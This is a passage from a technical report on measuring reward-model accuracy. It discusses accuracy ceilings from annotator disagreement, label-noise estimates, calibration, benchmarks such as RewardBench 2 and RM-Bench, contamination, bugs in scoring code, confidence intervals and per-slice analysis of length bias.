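The paper calculates its ceilings differently. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of votes on the winning side. The paper describes this as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the formula counts each designer's own vote as part of that majority. Leaving that vote out and counting ties as half gives about 60%. If all five designers tossed coins, the winning side would still get 68.75% of the votes on average, although nobody could predict a coin toss with better than 50% accuracy. (The paper lists 62.5%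 for this case, which is the chance of a 3–2 split.) The second ceiling, 76.7%, assumes a perfect score on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and chance accuracy on the rest. It also gives 68.75% for coin tosses.

The paper adds that accuracy above 78% probably means leaked test data or faulty labels. But if all comparisons are equally contested, a perfect predictor would match the five-vote majority about 83% of the time. The paper's own reward model reached 61.1%, and only 65.3% on unanimous comparisons, so it has room to improve under any of these ceilings.

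The coin-toss problem is general. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study estimating the lowest possible error as the average share of labels on the losing side. They prove that with few labels per item this estimate is too low on average, which makes the estimated accuracy ceiling too high. As labels are added, the bias shrinks quickly on clear items and slowly on close ones. They show that it is below 0.3 percentage points on a standard image dataset with about 50 labels per image, but preference datasets rarely have more than five labels per comparison. The formula based on agreement largely avoids this bias, because two labels per comparison are enough for an unbiased estimate of average agreement, but the formula gives only a range for the ceiling.

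Ushio and colleagues also show that an accuracy ceiling can be too low if the labels used to estimate it were collected differently from the test labels. For the same image dataset, researchers collected the extra labels using shrunken pictures, which were harder to recognise. The estimated lowest possible error was higher than the error an existing model had achieved. Likewise, a reward model tested against specialists' labels could exceed a ceiling estimated from hurried crowdworkers' labels.

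In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) measured how much the estimated performance ceiling depends on the choice of estimator. The main dataset has about 3.4 annotators per text, whom he split into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and one to evaluate the model. Depending on the estimator and the treatment of careless labels, between 38% and 103% of one classifier's error was unavoidable. The highest figure is impossible and means that the estimated ceiling was too low. He defends only the claim that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. On two tasks with two possible labels and about five annotators per text, the range was 41% to 64% for offensive language and 36% to 67% for irony. A team with three to five labels per comparison should expect similar uncertainty, so a single estimate isn't enough to conclude that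 a reward model is finished.

### Published estimates of label noise

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate how many labels are wrong in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Annotators | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | people | 38.97% |
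| SHP | people | 47.77% |

The estimates are the shares of samples flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained classifier's predictions. Nobody checked the labels by hand. A flag can mean that the label is wrong, that the classifier is wrong, or that people disagree. A classifier that has learned nothing conflicts with about half the labels in a balanced dataset, so SHP's 47.77% may mostly reflect a weak classifier. A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because Cleanlab won't flag mistakes that the annotators share and the classifier has learned.

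The method may also be a poor fit for some of the datasets. Pan and colleagues train on one answer at a time, each with its own score. When a comparison has two good answers, one still has to lose, and a classifier that sees only the losing answer may reasonably predict a high score. If the flagging step worked the same way, it would have counted some correct comparisons as noise.

Agreement rates give a rough check on the 39% estimate for HH-RLHF. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. If two crowdworkers also agree that often, between 24.5% and 37% of their labels go against the majority preference. The estimate is above that range even if every minority choice counts as an error, and many are not errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a program drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them went against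 the answer with the higher true score. This happened without annotator error because the scores were close enough that the formula often picked the lower-scoring answer.

A direct audit is more informative where the question has a factual answer. One listener checked 197 clips from *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset about whether a caller has finished speaking. The labels were right on 99.3% of clips where the two labelling sources agreed and 93.5% where they differed, or 97.1% overall after weighting. Three of the listener's verdicts later turned out to be wrong, so this estimate also needed correcting. An audit of preference labels can likewise estimate the error rate for false claims and broken code, but not for matters of taste.

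### Calibration

A reward model that gives the answer most annotators prefer a 51% chance of being chosen is as accurate as one that gives it a 99% chance, even though the first probability implies a nearly even split among annotators and the second implies near-unanimity. Calibration measures how closely these probabilities match the shares of annotators who chose each answer.

The usual method sorts test comparisons into bins by the probability that the reward model gives to its favourite. In the audit, the result might be:

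| Predicted probability | Average prediction | Comparisons | Annotator chose the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 120 | 66 (55%) |
| 60–70% | 65% | 130 | 81 (62%) |
| 70–80% | 75% | 150 | 107 (71%) |
| 80–90% | 85% | 200 | 156 (78%) |
| 90–100% | 97% | 400 | 340 (85%) |

The favourites won 750 times in total, which gives an accuracy of 75%. The table also shows that the reward model is overconfident where it is most certain. Annotators rejected its favourite in 15% of those comparisons, five times the 3% it predicted. If each comparison has several labels, the last column can include all of them.

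Log loss, the training loss from the start of the report, condenses this into one number when calculated on held-out comparisons. In the bottom row, predicting 97% each time gives an average loss of about 0.55, while predicting 85% would give about 0.42 with the same accuracy. Disagreement also limits how low log loss can go. If annotators split 83.9% to 16.1% on every comparison, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of about 0.44.

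A reward model can be well calibrated and still useless. Ushio and colleagues point out that a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated. If the labels A and B are assigned at random, a model that gives every answer a 50% chance is calibrated but can't tell good answers from bad ones. Opposite errors can also cancel out within a calibration bin. If annotators are unanimous on half of the bin's comparisons and evenly split on the rest, a prediction of 75% for all of them matches the bin's average but is wrong for every comparison. Collecting several labels per comparison reveals these errors. Zhang and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from 2024 gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed, and still 0.76 when most of them had called the answers tied.

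Training labels can cause such errors too. Some developers turn an annotator's stated strength of preference into a target probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest level and 0.65 for the weakest. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, call such values arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between the levels from the data. One annotator's strong preference doesn't mean that 95% of annotators would agree, so a team that uses these targets needs to check them against comparisons that several annotators have labeled.

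If a reward model is overconfident everywhere, dividing all its scores by a constant above 1 moves its probabilities closer to 50% without changing its accuracy. When the policy is trained on the score with a KL penalty weighted by λ, halving the scores has the same effect on the policy as doubling λ. Dividing all the scores doesn't help if the reward model is overconfident only about certain answers, such as long ones, because the policy would still gain too much by writing them.

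## How should a reward model's overall accuracy be measured?

The 75% accuracy in the invented audit is for one reward model on one set of 1,000 comparisons. The same model might score 65% or 90% on another set, because accuracy also depends on where the prompts, answers and labels come from and on how the test counts a success.

### Keeping the test separate from training

A team should split its data by prompt and not only by comparison. InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. A random split of these may put "A beats B" and "B beats C" in the training set and "A beats C" in the test set. The reward model will probably get that last one right even if it has learned nothing that helps with a new prompt. All comparisons that share a prompt should therefore go on the same side of the split, along with paraphrases of the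 prompt and copies with the answers in another order. *VERA* (2026), a paper on AI judges, scores each benchmark item with its four answers in four different orders and keeps all four versions together.

Ideally, the test labels also come from annotators who labelled none of the training data. To check how much this matters for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' labels and tested them on the fifth's. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out annotators and 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data. The gap is small, perhaps because all the annotators worked from the same instructions, and it could be larger for people outside the project. If the audit's first annotator also labelled training data, the 75% may overestimate accuracy on other people's labels by a few points.

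### Answers, labels and ties

When Malik and colleagues built the factuality questions for RewardBench 2, they found that reward models had more trouble detecting errors that language models made unprompted than errors that language models were told to insert. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that another benchmark, RM-Bench, creates its chat comparisons by inserting factual errors into good answers. RM-Bench's chat scores may therefore be a poor measure of how well a reward model detects natural mistakes.

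Reward models also slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models from several families rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and each family ranked language models from its own family higher than the other families did. A test set with answers from only one language model therefore favours some reward models over others.

The labels can record either what people preferred or which answer is correct. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from 2024, includes both kinds. Its preference labels come from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and its correctness labels come from exam questions, maths problems and programming tasks. Disagreement among people limits the accuracy a reward model can reach on the preference labels, but a perfect model could get close to 100% on the correctness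 labels.

A good score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, list two reward models that both score 76.7 on RewardBench 2. One of them, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, gets 64.2 on PPE's human preferences and 63.2 on correctness. The other, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, gets 52.3 and 54.8. GPT-4o beats both models on both parts of PPE, though it scores only 64.9 on RewardBench 2. (Figures as close to chance as QRM's can also come from a fault in the scoring code, which the table can't rule out.)

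Correlations between benchmarks can make them look more interchangeable than they are. Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human preferences had a correlation of 0.89. But three of the 17 were deliberately bad, and their extreme scores raised this correlation. In the same data, the correlation among the other 14 is only about 0.46.

Measuring accuracy requires a rule for ties, whether they come from the annotator or the model. When the annotator called a comparison a tie, there is no right answer, and most teams leave the comparison out. Doing so tends to raise accuracy, just as it raises measured agreement, so the team should report how many comparisons it dropped. A reward model that outputs a precise number almost never gives two answers the same score, but an AI judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 often does. Malik and colleagues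 give such a judge half a point if the right answer shares the top rating with one wrong answer, a third if it shares it with two, and a quarter if it shares it with three. A judge that gives all four answers the same rating then scores 25%, the same as guessing, whereas it would score 100% if equal ratings counted as wins.

### Two answers or four

In a pairwise test, the reward model is correct if it scores the preferred answer above one other answer. A best-of-K test requires it to score the right answer above all K − 1 wrong ones, with no partial credit, so random guessing would be correct 1/K of the time rather than half the time.

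No formula converts between pairwise accuracy and the share of prompts on which a reward model ranks the right answer first, because the relationship depends on how the errors are spread across prompts. Suppose each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model scores the right answer above any given wrong answer 75% of the time. If the right answer always beats either all three wrong answers or none, it ranks first on 75% of prompts. If the right answer never loses to more than one wrong answer, the errors are spread over three times as many prompts, and it ranks first on only 25%. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it ranks first on about 54%.

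Correcting for chance doesn't make the scores comparable either. In the bell-curve case, the reward model gets halfway from chance to a perfect score on pairs, but a little under 40% of the way on sets of four.

Wang and colleagues report both kinds of score for one of their reward models on the helpfulness part of the RMB benchmark. The model picked the best of two answers 80.0% of the time and the best of three 68.2% of the time. The bell-curve calculation predicts about 69% for three, but they don't say whether both scores used the same prompts.

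### RewardBench and its successor

Ai2's *RewardBench* appeared in March 2024 as the first public leaderboard for reward models. It uses pairs of answers from four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning) and counts a win when the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. In many pairs, the answers differ in "subtle, but verifiable" ways, such as a bug in a program. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks the benchmark as saturated on its *RewardBench* page, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

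RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, which Malik and colleagues selected from about 3,000 candidates. Around 70% are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. Each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, except in the Ties domain.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors, some natural and some made to order | two AI models had to agree |
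| Precise instructions | 160 | they break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | a program, then people |
| Math | 183 | the result is wrong | majority vote among AI answers, then people |
| Safety | 450 | they comply with a request that a chatbot should decline | GPT-4o with written criteria, then people |
| Focus | 495 | they answer a slightly different question | people checked the method, not every item |
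| Ties | 102 | they are wrong where several other answers are right | people |

The labels that Malik and colleagues call objective vary in how objective they are. A program can check whether a text contains the letter u, but the factuality labels depend on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 30% of the items were dropped because the two models disagreed, but any errors they share remain. In the safety domain, the right answer always declines the request at least in part, so a reward model that favoured refusals everywhere would score very well. RM-Bench guards against this by including 157 prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, where the right answer helps.

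The Ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. The gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model meets both conditions. If "green" got 1.2, the order would still be correct, but the spread of 1.8 would exceed the gap of 0.2. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green".

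The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. These are four of the 21 leading models in the benchmark's paper, with an additional last row that weights each domain by its number of prompts:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro (AI judge) | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 41.9 |
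| Math | 77.6 | 89.8 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 86.2 |
| Official average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Average by prompt | 88.7 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 81.3 |

Gemini scores almost three points higher than QRM on the official average, but more than two and a half points lower when every prompt counts equally. Both ways of averaging are valid. The official one keeps the large, nearly solved Safety and Focus domains from dominating the result, but it gives each Ties prompt almost five times the weight of each Focus prompt. A team that knows what its users ask for can choose weights to match.

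All four models score lowest in the precise instructions domain. The paper's introduction says leading models score below 40% in this domain, but 18 of the 21 models in its table score above 40%.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first benchmark. INF-ORM, for example, scored 95.0 on the first, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), and 76.5 on the second. Part of the drop comes from having four answers to choose from instead of two, which under the bell-curve assumption would by itself lower 95% to about 88%. The rest presumably comes from harder material and from losing any advantage developers had gained by tuning to the old benchmark.

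RewardBench 2 scores have not risen much in recent publications. Wang and colleagues' table, from the end of September 2026, covers about 20 reward models, and the highest score is 78.2, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The benchmark's own paper reported a higher score, 84.1, for a model that the newer table omits.

### Contamination and tuning

A reward model may have trained on the test prompts without its developers' knowledge. The company Skywork removed 4,957 comparisons from a widely used training set after they turned out to overlap with RewardBench's prompts. These were a small part of the training set, which still has about 80,000 comparisons, but they were more than RewardBench's total number of items, which is under 3,000.

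Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with 20 popular tests of language models and ruled out any overlap. This prevents a reward model from looking useful because the benchmark and the later test of the policy share questions. The check doesn't cover training data collected after the benchmark's release, so each team has to search its own data for the test prompts.

Developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on it, by keeping whichever version of their model scores best. Suppose 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 75%, and a team tests each on 1,000 comparisons. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 77.6% by luck alone. When all the versions are tested on the same comparisons, their errors overlap, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

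Malik and colleagues saw signs of such fitting to the first benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for other developers' reward models than for those they had trained themselves without tuning to either benchmark. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge RISE-Judge scores 99.3% on the first benchmark's maths and 54.6% on the second's, while RM-NLHF, a judge of the same size, scores 92.0% and 67.8%. A change of format alone would be unlikely to reverse the two judges' order.

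The remedy is to make all choices on one part of the data and report accuracy on another. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does this with RewardBench 2, developing its method on 100 prompts from each domain and testing on the remaining prompts. This leaves only 60 test prompts for precise instructions. The paper also excludes the Ties domain, so its averages aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

### Faults in the scoring code

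The same reward model can get different scores on the same data. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who changed only the batch size, the number of texts the program processes at once, and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3.

The investigation found several faults, not all of them in that model. When one type of model processed five identical copies of a text together, it gave them different scores, between −1.98 and −2.74. In another case, the program shortened long texts by cutting off the final token, where the reward model is supposed to produce its score. Some reward models output several numbers where the software expected one, and others received prompts in a format they had not been trained on.

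Fixing such faults reduced the variation but did not remove it. A strong reward model still scored 76.4%, 77.1% and 77.6% on 985 comparisons with batch sizes of 1, 5 and 20. Changing the batch size slightly changes how computers round numbers, which can reverse the order of two close scores. Interconnects gives an expected error of 1% to 3% for most results.

Before trusting its own accuracy figure, a team can check that a few texts get the same scores alone as in a batch, check that the longest answers aren't cut off, and try to reproduce a published reward model's score with the same code. An accuracy well below 50% on pairs suggests that the program has the sign wrong or that the model measures something else. In the Interconnects case, the user's model was built to score harmfulness, so high scores weren't meant to indicate good answers.

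### How precise is the accuracy?

Even a faultless test is only a sample. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of an accuracy measured on n of them is:

√[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n]

For the audit, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is 75% ± 2.7 points, or roughly 72% to 78%. Halving its width would take 4,000 comparisons. If the 1,000 comparisons came from 200 prompts, with the same correlation as in the earlier example on annotator agreement, the margin would grow to about ±3.6 points.

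Benchmark scores have similar margins of error. The 66.3% score on precise instructions is based on only 160 prompts, so its margin is about ±7 points. The overall average of 84.1 has a margin of about ±2 points, mostly from the three smallest domains.

These intervals are too pessimistic for comparing two reward models on the same items, because both models face the same hard and easy comparisons. Suppose the audit's team trains a new reward model that scores 77%, against 75% for the old one. The two intervals overlap heavily, but whether the improvement is real depends on how often the models differ:

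| | Similar models | Dissimilar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 630 |
| Only the new model right | 50 | 140 |
| Only the old model right | 30 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 200 | 110 |
| Difference in accuracy | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.3 to 3.7 | −1.2 to 5.2 |
| p-value | about 0.03 | about 0.24 |

Comparisons that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. McNemar's test therefore uses only the others. It asks how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as the two models did. A split of 50 to 30 is unlikely by chance, while 140 to 120 is quite ordinary. With b comparisons that only the new model gets right and c that only the old one does, the interval for the difference is:

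(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

The test needs each model's result on every item, which papers rarely publish. The Stanford AIMS Lab has released such results for 188 models on 1,824 items from Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2. If prompts have several comparisons each, a team should instead bootstrap over prompts, as for agreement, and recalculate the difference between the two models' accuracies for each resample. If accuracy is averaged over domains, the team should resample prompts separately within each domain.

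## What do slices show that overall accuracy hides?

In the invented audit, the first annotator preferred the longer answer in 800 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the reward model was right on 672 of those (84%). The annotator preferred the shorter answer in the other 200, and the reward model was right on only 78 of those (39%). The total is 750 correct, the same 75% as before. The 95% interval for the smaller slice is about 32% to 46%, so the reward model does worse there than random scores would. Always picking the longer answer would score 80% on the whole test set, five points higher than the reward model.

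The reward model scores the longer answer higher in 794 comparisons: 672 where annotators also preferred it, and 122 in the small slice, where they preferred the shorter one. If the policy's answers during training resembled the test answers, about four in five pairs would push it toward longer answers. Annotators may have preferred the longer answers because they contained more useful information, but adding words is easier than adding information, so a policy may get much of the same reward by padding its answers.

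The 39% doesn't prove a length bias, though, because the slice depends on the labels. When an annotator clicks the shorter answer by mistake, or has an unusual taste, the comparison lands in the small slice, and a reward model that predicts the usual preference gets it wrong. The two annotators agreed on 730 comparisons. If the second one also preferred the longer answer 800 times, the slices look like this:

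| First annotator preferred | Comparisons | Reward model agrees | Second annotator agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 800 | 672 (84%) | 665 (83%) |
| The shorter answer | 200 | 78 (39%) | 65 (33%) |

The second annotator does even worse than the reward model on the small slice, so the team should look at the 65 comparisons where both annotators chose the shorter answer. If the reward model is right on only 26 of them (40%), it probably favours longer answers. If it is right on 50 (77%), most of its 122 misses are on labels that the second annotator contradicted.

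### Length and style

A benchmark can avoid this problem by establishing which answer is right and then varying the style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected 1,327 prompts about chat, code, maths and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers and then rewrote each one, so that every answer exists in a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

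| Right answer | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed and formatted | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard cases, the wrong answer has a more elaborate style than the correct one. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", so it got this normal comparison right by 0.01. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence, so it got the hard comparison wrong.

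The first two rows below come from Liu, Yao and colleagues, and the next four come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The remaining scores come from *Patterning in Practice*, which trained a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B before and after re-weighting its training comparisons.

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
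| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original data | 66.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, re-weighted data | 66.4 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

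The first model had the best average in 2024 but scored below chance on hard cases, with 28.4% on hard maths and 30.7% on hard code. SOLAR, by contrast, does better when the right answer is the plainer one. The last two rows have almost the same average, but re-weighting moved 14 points of accuracy from the easy cases to the hard ones, so a team that looked only at the average would conclude that the new data had no effect.

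The strongest model from 2025 is nearly as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones, so a bias toward elaborate answers isn't inevitable. The bias is still common, though. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on the hard cases and found accuracies between 44.6% and 60.0%. Their figure for RM-Mistral-7B is about ten points higher than the one from 2024, perhaps because the two papers weight the domains differently, so it is safest to compare hard-case scores within one paper. Many recent papers don't report these scores separately. For example, *RightDiff* (2026) averages RM-Bench results across difficulty levels, and Wang and colleagues give only the overall score in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

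Liu, Miao and colleagues also tested the five models on Chatbot Arena votes where the user chose the response with the less appealing style. The models matched between 20% and 51% of those votes. This slice has the same weakness as the audit's because selecting comparisons by the user's vote collects the votes that other users would reverse.

Their better evidence comes from the effect on policies. They edited the final layer of RM-Mistral-7B so that its score depended less on traits such as length, confidence and flattery. Accuracy on the hard cases rose from 44.6% to 55.4%. They then used the original and edited models for best-of-n sampling and GRPO training, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The edited reward model led to less padding and flattery, at about the same judged quality. Liu, Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 with four policies trained with PPO. When the evaluation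 corrected for length and formatting, scores fell less for policies whose reward models did better on hard chat cases, though four policies are too few to establish much.

### Strength of preference

The audit left open whether the reward model's 250 misses fall on comparisons where the annotators were unsure. A team can find out if its annotators say how much better the chosen answer is. Meta's did so for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), and Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The early results remain the clearest published example of accuracy by margin:

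| Reward model, tested on its own domain | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

An overall accuracy of 63% or 64% looks low mostly because of errors on comparisons that annotators also found close. In the last margin column, the labels are probably close to random, so 55% may be near the highest accuracy a model can reach. Errors on "significantly better" comparisons are much more serious, and the helpfulness model got almost one in five of those wrong.

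The safety model is more accurate than the helpfulness model in every margin column, by almost 14 points in the first, but only 1.3 points more accurate overall. The safety test set must therefore contain a larger share of close comparisons. If the four margins had equal weight, the safety model would score about 73% and the helpfulness model about 66%.

*Llama 2* argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. A reward model that gets these comparisons wrong will push the policy toward answers that nearly everyone would reject. Accuracy on close comparisons also matters, because answers from a single policy are often similar in quality.

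Newer work often measures closeness in other ways. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues use a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and they treat a comparison as uncertain when the two ranges overlap heavily. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy was 80.8% overall and 88.1% without the least certain 30%. Accuracy on the dropped comparisons was therefore about 64%. This slice needs no extra labels, but it misses confident mistakes, which are the ones a policy can exploit most easily.

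*ResponseRank* (2025) used the MultiPref data to compare several signals of how strong a preference is. When the researchers added agreement among the four annotators to a reward model's training, its accuracy on RewardBench rose by three points. The time annotators took to answer was not useful. A team that didn't ask annotators how strong their preferences were can therefore slice by how many annotators agreed, provided several labelled each comparison.

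### Where the answers come from

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer equals the answer's true quality plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. If a strong model wrote one answer and a weak model the other, their true qualities might differ by 2, and the reward model would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. For two strong answers that differ by 0.5, the same reward model would be right about 64% of the time.

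Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an older reward model, gets 93.1% on RewardBench and 64.7% on RM-Bench, though both test whether it prefers the better of two answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues criticise older benchmarks for taking the better answer from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model. This makes the gap in quality large and lets a reward model succeed by recognising the stronger model's style. The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts and in how they deliberately make style conflict with quality, so the quality gap explains only part of the 28-point difference.

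Natural errors are also harder for reward models to detect than errors produced on request (see the section on overall accuracy). When building their factuality questions, Malik and colleagues found no clear difference in difficulty between prompts whose four answers all came from one language model and prompts whose answers came from several.

The language model used as the judge may also have written some of the answers. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) measures favouritism as the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the test label marks that answer as better. The subtraction is necessary because a good model's answer may really be better. The results suggest that this favouritism was not a major source of error on the benchmark.

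Accuracy can't be measured on pairs of equally good answers, because neither ranking is right. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models that separate good answers from bad ones very well can still give quite different scores to equally good ones. The slice of equally good answers needs a test like RewardBench 2's Ties domain.

The most relevant slice for a team about to train a policy contains answers from that policy. Meta collected new comparisons every week using answers from its latest chat model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy's answers become unlike those in the reward model's training data. Measuring accuracy separately for each week's comparisons would show a fall that an average over all the weeks could hide.

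### Whose preferences, and in which language

A reward model can also serve some people better than others. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, human raters gave the first kind 4.84 to 4.93 and the second kind 1.44 to 1.49. The most accurate reward model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, which scored 72.4% on art, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, scored 66.6% to 71.9%.

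These figures are hard to interpret because the reward models in the main test were given no information about the user. Without it, a model should score about 50% if the two answers differ only in how well they meet the user's wishes. The higher scores mean either that many users want the same things or that the rejected answers are worse in general. The raters' scores partly support the second explanation, since the rejected answers scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. Adding users' past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy, while adding a list of likely wishes that another model had inferred from those questions restored it and often raised it further.

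Ma and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small policy, and to train that policy with PPO. Another AI model judged how well the results met each user's wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both are weak, though Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor. Two older personalised test sets had even lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. All the published values could have come from ranking just six reward models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance.

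A study of culture and language has stronger downstream results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built 8,576 questions in ten languages about local knowledge, values, safety and idioms. Each has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. These are three of the ten best models:

| Reward model | English | German | Arabic | Vietnamese | Average of ten languages |
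|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (AI judge) | 71.5 | 83.4 | 69.9 | 78.4 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.9 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 69.9 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 77.5 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 64.3 | 71.0 |

INF-ORM has the highest English score of the ten and the lowest average. A team that tested only in English would choose it and then train a Vietnamese chatbot on a reward model 14 points worse than the best available. Comparing one model's scores across languages is less reliable because the questions also differ. The Arabic questions may be harder than the German ones.

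Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 20 reward models for best-of-16 sampling and 17 for GRPO training, and tested the resulting answers on three sets of cultural questions. After GRPO training, benchmark accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' scores. Accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%, so translating a general test evidently doesn't make it a test of local knowledge. GPT-4o helped write the benchmark's questions and also graded two of the three downstream tests, so part of the close relationship may reflect how GPT-4o grades cultural appropriateness.

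A team can calculate accuracy on its own data separately for each annotator or group of annotators. If accuracy is low for one annotator, the team can check that person's repeated comparisons to see whether careless work is the cause.

### Choosing slices

The team should define most of its slices before it sees any results. Good candidates are traits that a policy can easily change, such as length, formatting, confident wording and agreement with the user. Slices can also reflect how the data was produced, such as the language, the annotator group, the strength of preference and the source of the answers. Each slice needs an exact rule. "Shorter" might mean at least 20% fewer words, because a two-word difference reveals little about length.

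Choosing slices afterwards makes results hard to trust even when the choice is reasonable. To relate RM-Bench scores to trained policies, Liu, Yao and colleagues used accuracy on hard cases for maths and safety but on normal cases for code, explaining that code usually has a uniform style. They report a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), but readers can't tell how many other combinations would have given a lower correlation.

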